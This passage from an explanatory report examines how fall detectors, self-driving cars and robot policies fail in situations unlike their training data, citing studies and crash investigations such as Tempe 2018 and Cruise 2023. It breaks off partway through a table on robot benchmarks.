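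An actor knows the fall is coming and usually lands on something soft. A staged fall is closer to the girl's game than to her grandfather's accident, because the actor also goes down on purpose and only pretends to lose control. A model trained on clips of staged falls learns to label pretend falls as falls. Actors also tend to get up at once, so most staged datasets contain little footage of the fallen state, when a person remains on the ground.

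Real falls happen in more cluttered places than staged ones. In *Camera-based fall detection using real-world versus simulated data*, Debard, Mertens and colleagues (2015) filmed older people at home for months and analysed 21 of their falls. The person was using a walking aid in 38% of the falls and pushed furniture out of place in 67%. Something hid part or all of the person's body afterwards, also in 67%. In 86%, the person stayed on the floor for a long time and needed help to get up. The staged dataset used for comparison has one actor in one sparsely furnished room.

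Newer methods still have trouble when something hides the person's body, and an ordinary test may not reveal this. In *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection*, Haque, Kosinski and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reducing a person to a few moving points. When they divided staged clips at random into training and test sets, the two methods did about equally well. When something blocked the view, the method that looks for specific body joints missed about half the falls, while the other still detected most.

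Staged datasets also simplify everything that isn't a fall. The one Debard and colleagues used has 25 falls and 24 other events, in which the actor crouches, sits down or lies on a sofa. Their home videos show whole days in which people changed clothes, had visitors, moved chairs and switched lights on and off.

### Early tests on real falls

Bagalà and colleagues tested thirteen published fall-detection algorithms for accelerometers, motion sensors that were worn at the waist. The algorithms detected an average of 57% of 29 real falls, and the best detected 83%. They raised between 3 and 85 false alarms in a day of monitoring. One algorithm had detected every simulated fall in its developers' test. Most of the real falls came from patients with a rare disease that impairs balance, so the exact percentages may not hold for older people in general.

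Debard and colleagues found a similar gap with cameras. Their detector separated the person from the background, then used the shape and angle of their outline and the speed of their head and body. It detected 22 of 25 staged falls and raised five false alarms. They also tested it on 21 real falls at home, each with the 24 hours of video before it. With the same weighting of missed falls against false alarms, the detector found only 4 of the 21 and raised about six false alarms a day. A more sensitive version found 13 but raised 3,753 false alarms, or 179 a day.

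Most of those false alarms happened because the software lost track of the person. It began tracking a visitor or a piece of furniture instead, or treated someone who had sat still for a long time as part of the background. Current models are much better at finding people in a picture, so 179 false alarms a day is a poor guide to how they would perform.

Two of the five false alarms on the staged videos happened instead when the actor deliberately dropped onto a sofa to lie down. Debard and colleagues call these "intended" falls and note that they could be dangerous for an older person. Better tracking wouldn't prevent these errors, because the detector was already following the right person.

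Staging falls more realistically may help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a wearable detector whose developers had people imitate the most common ways older adults fall. The detector caught 8 of 10 real falls and raised 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour, which would be roughly one to four in 24 hours. Ten falls are too few for a precise comparison with the earlier algorithms. Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020) later used recordings of 143 real falls in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, but those came from worn sensors and can't be used to train a camera system.

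### Testing on accident videos

Schneider and colleagues presented OmniFall at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2026. It combines three kinds of video:

| Part | Source | Videos | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged falls | Eight existing datasets with 101 people | 2,164 | 14 hours |
| Accidents | Oops, the collection of "fail" clips | 818 | 2.7 hours |
| Synthetic falls | Wan 2.2, a video-generation model | 12,000 | 17 hours |

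The length of the staged part counts each event once, even if several cameras filmed it. The original datasets used incompatible labels, often just "fall" and "no fall", so ten annotators relabelled every video frame by frame. The sixteen labels cover nine movements, six resting states such as "fallen", "lying" and "sitting", and "other". Nearly every video got a second check, and the team discussed unclear cases.

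Schneider and colleagues trained the video network VideoMAE separately on seven of the staged datasets. They tested each model on people from the same dataset who weren't in its training videos, and then on the accident videos. The F1 score reflects both missed falls and false alarms.

| Training dataset | Fall F1, own test set | Fall F1, accidents | Share of accidental falls detected |
|---|---|---|---|
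| Le2i | 100 | 58.8 | 56.8% |
| CMDFall | 93.0 | 52.3 | 51.1% |
| GMDCSA24 | 74.3 | 47.0 | 37.8% |
| EDF | 100 | 24.8 | 15.6% |
| UP-Fall | 72.9 | 16.9 | 9.5% |
| OCCU | 94.1 | 14.5 | 8.7% |
| CAUCAFall | 90.0 | 13.8 | 8.0% |

A model's score on the test set of the dataset it was trained on poorly predicted its score on accidents. Training on CAUCAFall gave a better score than training on GMDCSA24 when each model was tested on its own dataset's test set, but a much worse score on accidents. The test sets of EDF, OCCU and GMDCSA24 contain one person each, so a high score there may mean only that the model works for that person in that room.

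The low scores came mainly from missed falls. The model trained on UP-Fall raised no alarm for 99.6% of the non-falls in the accident videos, but it also missed more than 90% of the falls. A family with this detector might get no false alarms from the girl's game, but also no alarm when her grandfather falls.

Unlike the staged videos, many of the accident videos show sports or outdoor scenes, often filmed with a moving camera. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that spectacular falls are overrepresented, and they chose clips in which the fall is clearly visible. The drop in scores therefore can't be attributed only to the falls being real rather than staged, and a good score on these videos wouldn't show that a model can recognise a slow slide off a sofa.

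### More varied training videos

Schneider and colleagues then trained the same network on broader collections. The second column below gives the F1 score for detecting the fall itself in accident videos, and the third gives the score for recognising the fallen state.

| Model or training data | Fall F1 | Fallen F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CMDFall, the largest staged dataset | 52.3 | 16.6 |
| All staged datasets | 61.2 | 39.4 |
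| Synthetic videos | 64.2 | 42.3 |
| Staged and synthetic videos | 65.6 | 41.0 |
| Staged, synthetic and some accident videos | 76.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 67.8 | 29.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, zero-shot | 68.0 | 31.0 |

Training on the combined staged datasets produced considerably higher scores on both measures than training on CMDFall alone. The training footage, counting every camera angle, grew only from 49.8 to 61.5 hours, so the greater variety of people, rooms and viewpoints probably explains most of the gain.

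The synthetic videos are even more varied. They show people in six age groups, from toddlers to the elderly, in more than a thousand places, with 30 causes of falling, such as slipping on ice. Schneider and colleagues compared the collections using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets of representations differ in their average and spread. With VideoMAE's representations, the distance from the accident videos was 2,289 for the synthetic videos and 4,061 for the closest staged dataset. They suggest that the synthetic videos are closer because they, like the accident videos, contain many outdoor scenes, so part of the gain may come from more familiar settings instead of more realistic falls.

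Generated videos can also introduce new shortcuts. Wan 2.2 tended to show people smiling as they fell, so Schneider and colleagues added expressions such as "startled" and "panicked" to their prompts. This made the falls look more plausible, but a detector trained on these clips could learn to associate falling with frightened faces and then miss a girl who trips during a chase and laughs as she falls.

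Accident videos helped most. Adding a tenth of them to the training set raised the fall score by 10.4 points, compared with 4.4 points from adding 9,600 synthetic videos to the staged ones. But the added videos came from the same kind of internet compilation as the test videos, so the model may have partly adapted to their filming style, and the gain could be smaller for a camera on a bookshelf.

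### Fallen people with the label "lying"

The two vision-language models in the table had no special training for falls, yet they detected accidental falls about as well as the networks trained on staged and synthetic videos. They were much worse at recognising people who had already fallen. On UP-Fall, they labelled 95% to 97% of fallen people as "lying", and on CMDFall they recognised fewer than 3% of fallen people correctly. If such a system misses the grandfather sliding off the sofa, it will probably label him as "lying" rather than "fallen", and nobody will be alerted.

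Some of these errors may be unavoidable. If a person stays on the floor for a long time, a two-second clip from that period may not show the fall.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that recognising the fallen state seems to require training for that task, but their experiments with instructions weaken this conclusion. In the main test, the models received a list of the sixteen labels without definitions, so the instructions didn't specify that "lying" was only for people who had lain down on purpose. In a separate test with a simpler instruction, adding definitions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's fallen score from 21.6 to about 45, slightly above the 42.3 of the best network trained without accident videos. Even with definitions, the model recognised fewer than 38% of the clips that showed the fallen state.

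Other changes to the instruction made the model more likely to report falls. Telling it to act as a fall-detection specialist raised the share of falls detected from 85.2% to 92.8%, but specificity fell from 75.9% to 64.8%, meaning the model reported a fall in about 35% of the clips that didn't show one. Both models are small by current standards, so larger ones could do better.

### Gemini on thermal video

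In October 2026, Junca and Junca published a test of a newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini assesses clips from the home system they are developing, which uses a thermal camera and a microphone. A thermal camera records heat instead of light, so it shows a person's posture but not their face. The system has Gemini sample eight frames a second, which makes it less likely to skip the fall.

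The first test used the staged falls from eHomeSeniors, filmed at 32 by 24 pixels without sound. Gemini detected 279 of 414 falls, or 67%, and raised no false alarm in 499 clips of other behaviour, including 315 in which people lay on the floor and got up again. These figures leave out falls from a bed. Gemini detected none of the 24 bed falls, and it reported a fall 12 times when someone merely lay down on the bed.

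Gemini also had to explain each answer, and for 87 of the 135 missed falls it described a deliberate movement, such as crouching, kneeling or sitting down. These descriptions were partly right, because the actors did go down on purpose. Junca and Junca attribute these misses partly to how quickly the actors got up. Gemini detected 77% of the falls in which the person was still on the floor at the end of the clip, and 62% of those in which the person had got up. Staying on the floor may therefore make a real fall easier to recognise, although a girl playing dead also stays there.

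For another 34 missed falls, Gemini answered that the person had gone out of view. Its instructions excluded such cases, under a rule that Junca and Junca had written for a camera placed low behind a bed. In 28 of the 34, Gemini's explanation described a collapse or a rapid drop before rejecting the fall.

Removing that one sentence raised the share of falls detected from 69% to 83% in clips of the two people Junca and Junca had kept for the final test. It added no false alarms in 182 other clips of the same two people. In the home, Gemini detected all nine visible staged falls, up from four. But it also reported a fall in both clips of someone deliberately lying down on the floor, which it hadn't done with the full instruction. Those clips are the closest in this study to the girl's game, though two are too few to prove much.

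The answers also depended on the model version. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 86% of the falls by the same two people, Gemini 3.7 Flash 80% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 69%. None of the three raised a false alarm in the laboratory clips of those people. A company that switches to a newer model could therefore make a family's camera miss more falls. Repeating the same instruction with the same Gemini model also changed the answer on 4% of the laboratory clips.

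Sound helped when the camera couldn't see the landing. With an older instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash detected 10 of 15 of these falls with the soundtrack and 5 without it. Lower resolution made detection worse. When Junca and Junca reduced the laboratory videos to 8 by 6 pixels, about what the cheapest thermal sensors record, Gemini detected only 34% of the falls by the two test people.

Gemini reported no falls in the 22 home clips that began with someone already on the floor after a staged fall. Some of these clips came from a simulated "long lie" of about 20 minutes. Gemini was prompted to detect whether an upright person had collapsed, so a person who was already down didn't count. Junca and Junca note that a quiet, slow collapse in a busy room may not trigger the system. If the grandfather's slide went unnoticed for that reason, later clips of him on the carpet wouldn't raise an alarm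 either.

### From the laboratory to one bedroom

The home test ran for eight days in a bedroom with a desk. It included 76 hours of ordinary life, during which the system sent 395 clips for review. Junca and Junca also tried two conventional detectors on the same clips. One was a classifier trained on laboratory falls, and the other was a simple rule that reports a fall when the top of a warm shape drops quickly and stays down.

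| Detector | Laboratory falls detected | Visible home falls detected | False alarms in ordinary home clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, full instruction | 69% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 395 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, one sentence removed | 83% | 9 of 9 | 0 of 73 |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 6 of 9 | 45 of 395 |
| Simple rule | 94% | 7 of 9 | 76 of 395 |

The trained classifier did best in the laboratory, where it detected every fall, but it raised 14.2 false alarms per day in the home. The simple rule raised 23.9 per day. Gemini missed some laboratory falls but raised no false alarms in the home.

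The study gives only a rough idea of how many falls Gemini would detect. Gemini detected four of the nine visible home falls, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 73% for the true rate. Members of the team staged all nine on a single afternoon, because the camera covered most of the floor on only one day. All the actors, at home and in the laboratory, were much younger than the people the system is meant for.

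Both authors founded Senecta, which is developing the device and paid for the study. They excluded one afternoon from the hours they counted as ordinary life because they had been testing the system at the time, but they did so after noticing that Gemini had reported a fall. In the clip it flagged, someone drops behind the bed and comes back on all fours. They disclose the exclusion, and including the afternoon would change the result only to one false alarm in 80 hours.

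### How false alarms add up

At 14.2 false alarms a day, the trained classifier would raise about 5,200 a year. If the grandfather fell twice a year and the classifier detected both falls, only about one alarm in 2,600 would be for a real fall. His family would probably have stopped responding long before the first fall.

The classifier raised false alarms about ten times as often at home as in the laboratory. It reported a fall in 1.1% of the laboratory clips without one and in 11.4% of the ordinary home clips. The home system sent about 125 clips a day for review, so there were about 14 false alarms a day, compared with the 1.4 expected from the laboratory rate.

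With only two falls a year, any detector also needs very high specificity. At 125 clips a day, it would classify about 45,500 clips a year. Even if it detected both falls, it could raise only two false alarms in that time for half of its alarms to be right, which requires a specificity of about 99.996%.

Gemini's zero false alarms in 76 hours don't show that it meets this standard. If false alarms occur independently and a system averages r of them every 76 hours, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−r). This chance falls to 2.5% when r is about 3.7, or 1.2 false alarms a day, which Junca and Junca give as the upper limit of their 95% interval. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no false alarms to more than 400 a year. The system would have to run for about 110 days without a false alarm to lower the limit to one a month.

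These limits apply only to similar rooms and activities. Junca and Junca list desk work, conversations, sitting, resting and people walking past, but no children's games. A detector could raise many more false alarms in a living room where a six-year-old regularly throws herself onto the carpet.

### Children's falls

No published test seems to compare children's play with their falls, although a brief search could have missed one. Existing studies on children cover related problems.

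Yang, Tsui and colleagues (2024), in *Falling Detection of Toddlers Based on Improved YOLOv8 Models*, come closest. They collected 230 home videos of toddlers aged 13 to 30 months who were playing on or near furniture before they fell from it. Their system finds the centre of the child's head and body and marks the bed or sofa as a safe zone. It classifies the child as safe if the head is inside the zone, at risk if only the body is inside, and in danger if both are outside.

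The system was right on 96.3% of 300 test clips, but it classifies danger by the child's position, regardless of how the child got there. Its rule therefore labels a toddler who climbs down from the sofa to fetch a toy the same way as one who falls off headfirst, and labels a girl playing on the carpet as in danger the whole time. The reported specificity of 95% comes from 60 clips of toddlers who were safe, so it doesn't show how the system would classify play on the floor.

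Earlier projects tried to prevent falls instead of detecting them. *A Study on Detection of Risk Factors of a Toddler's Fall Injuries* (Na, 2009) developed ways to find clutter on the floor and detect when a toddler climbs furniture. *Fall Risk Assessment and Early-Warning for Toddler Behaviors at Home* (Yang and Chuang, 2013) used a depth camera to estimate risk from a toddler's posture, movement, balance and height above the floor. Such a system can warn a parent without determining whether a later drop is accidental, but it could also warn about a lot of normal play.

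OmniFall provides some evidence on whether detectors trained on adults work for children. In one experiment, Schneider and colleagues trained a model on synthetic videos of young and middle-aged adults and tested it on synthetic toddlers, children and older people. The model missed markedly more falls in these groups, and its F1 score also dropped for toddlers. Since all the videos were synthetic, the result may partly reflect how the video generator, Wan 2.2, depicts children. The experiment also had no label for play, so it can't show how often the model would mistake a game for a fall.

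A detector that correctly recognised every child's fall might still not be useful to a parent. *Assessment System for Child Head Injury from Falls* describes a daycare study in which children aged one to three wore headbands with motion sensors. They fell from heights between one centimetre and one metre, and only one child was injured, slightly. A parent alerted to every such fall would mostly be interrupted for nothing, so a detector for children would also have to judge whether the child is hurt.

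## How do self-driving cars fail in situations they were not trained on?

In the best-documented cases, self-driving cars detected something in or near their path but misjudged what it was, where it would go or how to respond. A test car in Arizona detected a woman 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. A driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Companies rarely disclose what is in their training data, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a situation was missing. Some of the failures also came from rules that engineers wrote, which more training data alone would not have changed.

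### From sensors to steering

A conventional self-driving system works in steps. Detection finds objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Classification labels each object, for example as a vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. Tracking links the detections of each object over time, which gives its speed and direction. Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning sets the car's own path and speed. Engineers often call the first three steps "perception".

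A fall detector's label is its final output, but a self-driving car uses the label to predict how an object will move. Suppose a woman is 7 metres to the left of a car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. She will reach it in five seconds, and so will a car that is 100 metres from that point and travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). If the software labels her a pedestrian and has tracked her for a moment, it can extend her movement and predict a collision. If it labels her a vehicle, it may predict that she will follow her lane and stay 7 metres from the car's path. If it labels her an unknown object and assumes that such objects stand still, it will also predict no collision.

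A late correction may not help. The car can stop within 100 metres by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared. If the software corrects the label when only 30 metres remain, the car has to brake at 6.7 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop.

Some newer systems replace several or all of these steps with one network that takes in sensor data and produces a path for the car. Developers train it end to end, adjusting all its weights together, for example to make its path resemble a human driver's. Such a network doesn't need a fixed list of labels, so a change of label can't disrupt its prediction. It can also respond to a woman pushing a bicycle without first classifying her as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

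A driving network can still confuse situations that look alike. If it represents a woman walking beside a bicycle in nearly the same way as a cyclist riding along the lane, it will plan nearly the same path for both. Rare situations also add little to the average training loss, as with the girl's game in a large video collection. After a crash, investigators may find no intermediate label that shows what went wrong, unless the developers also trained the network to produce one.

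### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The nearest crosswalk was about 116 metres away. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates accidents but can't enforce safety rules, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified her:

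| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
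| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions and, with no record of her movement, usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software combined that history with a "goal", the usual destination of that kind of object. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally continue along it, so the software predicted that Herzberg would travel alongside the car, although she was walking across its path.

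The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and that label would have only partly solved the problem. It gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could use their speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it continuously recognised them as pedestrians. The design therefore relied most on stable labels away from crosswalks, where it had no assumed goal to use instead.

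The sequence of labels doesn't show why the software kept changing them. People walking beside bicycles may have been rare in its training data, but distance or sensor limits could also explain the changes.

The planning software removed the last chance to avoid the crash. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software began one second of "action suppression", holding off braking so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Like a high threshold in a fall detector, the delay reduced false alarms but slowed the response to real emergencies.

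The car covered about 19 metres in that second. It then sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because its rules didn't allow maximum braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. When the suppression began, the car was roughly 22 metres from her and would have needed about 21 metres to stop at that rate. Full braking at that moment might barely have prevented the crash, and even with a short delay in the brakes, it would have greatly reduced the speed of impact.

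The operator was supposed to intervene in such an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months earlier.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune also reports that the company told investigators its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the car hit her. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, so braking at 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. But Uber was assessing its own software on a crash its engineers had already studied, which doesn't show how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

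### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and about two seconds later she landed in front of the robotaxi.

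Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted technical review by the engineering firm Exponent. Until the first collision, the robotaxi's software correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. A deep network predicted paths consistent with the two colliding. But the planning software only checked whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not what might happen if they hit each other.

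When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, she tumbled over its bonnet and roof. Within a second, the robotaxi's software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. After that, it detected only that something occupied the space ahead. The robotaxi braked in response, but so late that it slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

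The software recognised the woman while she walked and stood but lost her as she fell. Her unusual posture may have contributed, but she was also moving quickly, and just before the impact the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. One crash isn't enough to determine how much her posture alone mattered.

The software next used its tracking data from just before the impact to work out where the car had hit her. It had detected her too inconsistently for the data to show her actual position, so it wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact led the car to pull over to the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, a map error about the lane's edge kept the software from accepting the position as a place to stop.

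The car stopped, started again a twentieth of a second later and dragged the woman about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

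Exponent found that the intermittent labels did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the software treated everything except vehicles as a possible person. That precaution did not help when the software got an object's position wrong.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman replies that the car could have stopped if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane, and that it had earlier warning signs.

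Exponent's own timing supports Koopman's second point. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so software designed to brake after the first collision would have had about two seconds to respond. Nobody disputes that the robotaxi was wrong to drive on after hitting her. Exponent agrees that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have continued without checking.

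### Waymo and school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop and wait when they meet a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly stopped for such buses, then driven on when they should have waited.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta in September 2025. A Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along its other side. In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that one car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street.

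The cars had evidently detected something that required them to stop, so the failure came later, either in judging whether the bus's signals were still active or in deciding when to continue. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo blamed a software issue and updated its cars on 17 November 2025. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles the following month.

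An incident on 12 January 2026, after the update, involved a human mistake. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a robotaxi in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Requesting help was reasonable, since the car evidently couldn't answer the question itself. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

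In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after the update. That alone doesn't prove the update was useless, because the period after it was much longer than the time the recalled software had been in use, which *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* puts at only about three months. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), but police don't necessarily issue a citation for every violation. The cause of the later incidents has not been determined.

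### A flooded road

A Waymo recall in May 2026 gives a clearer example of a planning failure. TTNews reports that on 20 April an empty robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that could cause a car on a faster road to slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane.

When a Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded road, better detection would not necessarily have helped, because the software had no adequate response to what it detected. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026), updated its maps and tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent fix.

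### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but its front right hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

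NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) instead says that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The difference could affect how early the car's sensors could have detected her and how predictable it was that someone would step out.

The car braked before the impact, so it had detected something. It is still unclear whether it should already have been driving more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether it showed appropriate caution, given the nearby school, the time of day and the other children. The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. If a car starts braking half a second after a child appears and then slows at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph, but only about 4 from 10 mph.

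A model that uses the carpet to label a girl's game relies too much on the setting. Near a school, however, the setting is a good reason to slow down before any child is visible. If the car was going too fast, the error was in prediction or planning, because the car failed to allow for a child it couldn't yet detect. As of December 2026, neither agency appears to have published a cause.

### Questions about accident videos

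Crash investigations examine one failure in detail but can't show how often such failures occur. *AccidentBench* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests general-purpose models on many unusual situations, using about 2,000 videos and more than 19,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Road accidents make up 83% of the material, and the rest shows ships and aircraft. The questions cover the order and number of events, the positions of objects, and what someone intends or should do. One asks what a driver who broke a traffic rule should have done to avoid the collision.

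Easy questions have about three options, medium questions have six, and hard questions require an exact answer from a longer list. These are the scores on road accidents:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 48.3% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 40.6% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 43.1% | 25.8% |
| InternVL2.5, 26 billion parameters | 56.3% | 35.4% | 23.9% |

Guessing would be right about 33% of the time on the easy questions and 17% on the medium ones. On hard questions about intentions and actions, GPT-5 scored 33.4% and GPT-4o 13.2%.

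GPT-5 did much worse on long videos, answering 18.0% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 45.9% for short videos and 48.1% for medium-length ones. To save money, Gu and colleagues used only a sample of the questions, apparently 150 for the long videos, of which GPT-5 answered 27 correctly, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

These scores are weak evidence of how often a car would crash. The models answer questions about recorded video instead of controlling a vehicle, and a model that miscounts the cars in a scene might still choose the right manoeuvre. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The road videos come from YouTube and other public sources, so newer models may have trained on some of them. Those models could score higher because they have seen the clips, even if they handle rare situations no better.

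### What crash rates can show

A robotaxi could handle some rare situations badly and still be safer overall than a human driver. Waymo claims to have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). A fair comparison has to match the roads, weather and times of day, and account for minor crashes that human drivers never report.

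A system can perform well on average and still do badly in rare situations. Suppose human drivers injure 1,200 pedestrians over some distance, 12 of whom were already lying in the road. Over the same distance, robotaxis injure 100, of whom 36 were lying in the road. The robotaxis then injure one-twelfth as many pedestrians overall, but three times as many who were lying in the road. Similarly, a fall detector can have a specificity of 95% and still raise an alarm for nearly every child who tumbles in play.

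Crashes in rare situations also show up in the figures only after a great deal of driving. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, if one kind of situation caused a serious crash every 100 million miles on average, the fleet would have about one such crash a year. There would be about a 35% chance of none in a given year, so a year without one would be weak evidence that the problem had gone away.

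Crash rates also leave out mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. In January 2026, Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* quoted Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, saying that none of the school-bus incidents had involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Both statements may be true, but a crash comparison would record no accident for the car that drove on while a student was crossing in Austin.

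## How do robots fail in settings they were not trained on?

Robot arms often fail in a changed scene by repeating a movement that worked in training. If someone moves a bottle, the arm may reach for the place where the bottle used to be. A new camera position or a different starting pose can cut the success rate from above 90% to below 10%. The best models of 2026 handle many of these changes much better, but they still have trouble when objects are rearranged a lot. Nearly all of this evidence is about objects, and there is very little on robots that misread what a person is doing.

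### From an instruction to a movement

The program that chooses a robot's movements is called a policy. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers make by adapting a VLM to control a robot. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from the company Physical Intelligence.

Suppose the father asks a household robot to put the toy sword in the basket. The robot's model receives the instruction, images from several cameras and the robot's current joint angles. A VLM with about 4 billion parameters processes these inputs, and a smaller network, the "action expert", produces a short series of movements called an action chunk. The robot usually carries out only part of the chunk before taking new images and repeating the process.

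The action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into a chunk of movements in several small steps. Each step adds δ × v, where δ is the step size and v is the network's output. Developers train the network to imitate movements recorded mainly while people steered robots through tasks. If the sword lay in the same spot in every recording, the network could reproduce the recorded movements without learning to find the sword.

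A robot's mistake can affect what its camera records next, whereas a fall detector's mistake on one clip doesn't change the next clip. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboColosseum* that each action a robot takes affects the conditions for its later actions. If the gripper stops two centimetres short of the sword, the camera on the robot's wrist may show a view that appears in none of the training recordings. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which can take the robot further from familiar views.

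In a hypothetical task of 22 chunks, each chunk has a 2% chance of an error from which the robot can't recover, so the robot succeeds 0.98^22, or 64%, of the time. If an unfamiliar room raises that chance to 5%, the success rate falls to 32%.

*LIBERO-VPro* (Li, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured a related build-up of errors in LingBot-VA, a policy that also predicts what its cameras will show next. When it received its own predictions instead of new camera images, its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8% overall, and from 98% to 22% on the longest tasks. An ordinary robot keeps receiving real images, which give it a chance to correct itself.

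### Changing one thing at a time

Many tests of VLAs use LIBERO, in which a simulated robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Its standard test repeats the training tasks with only tiny changes in where the objects start, so a policy can score well by memorising those tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore changed one of seven factors at a time. The table shows the success rates of three of the policies tested.

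| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
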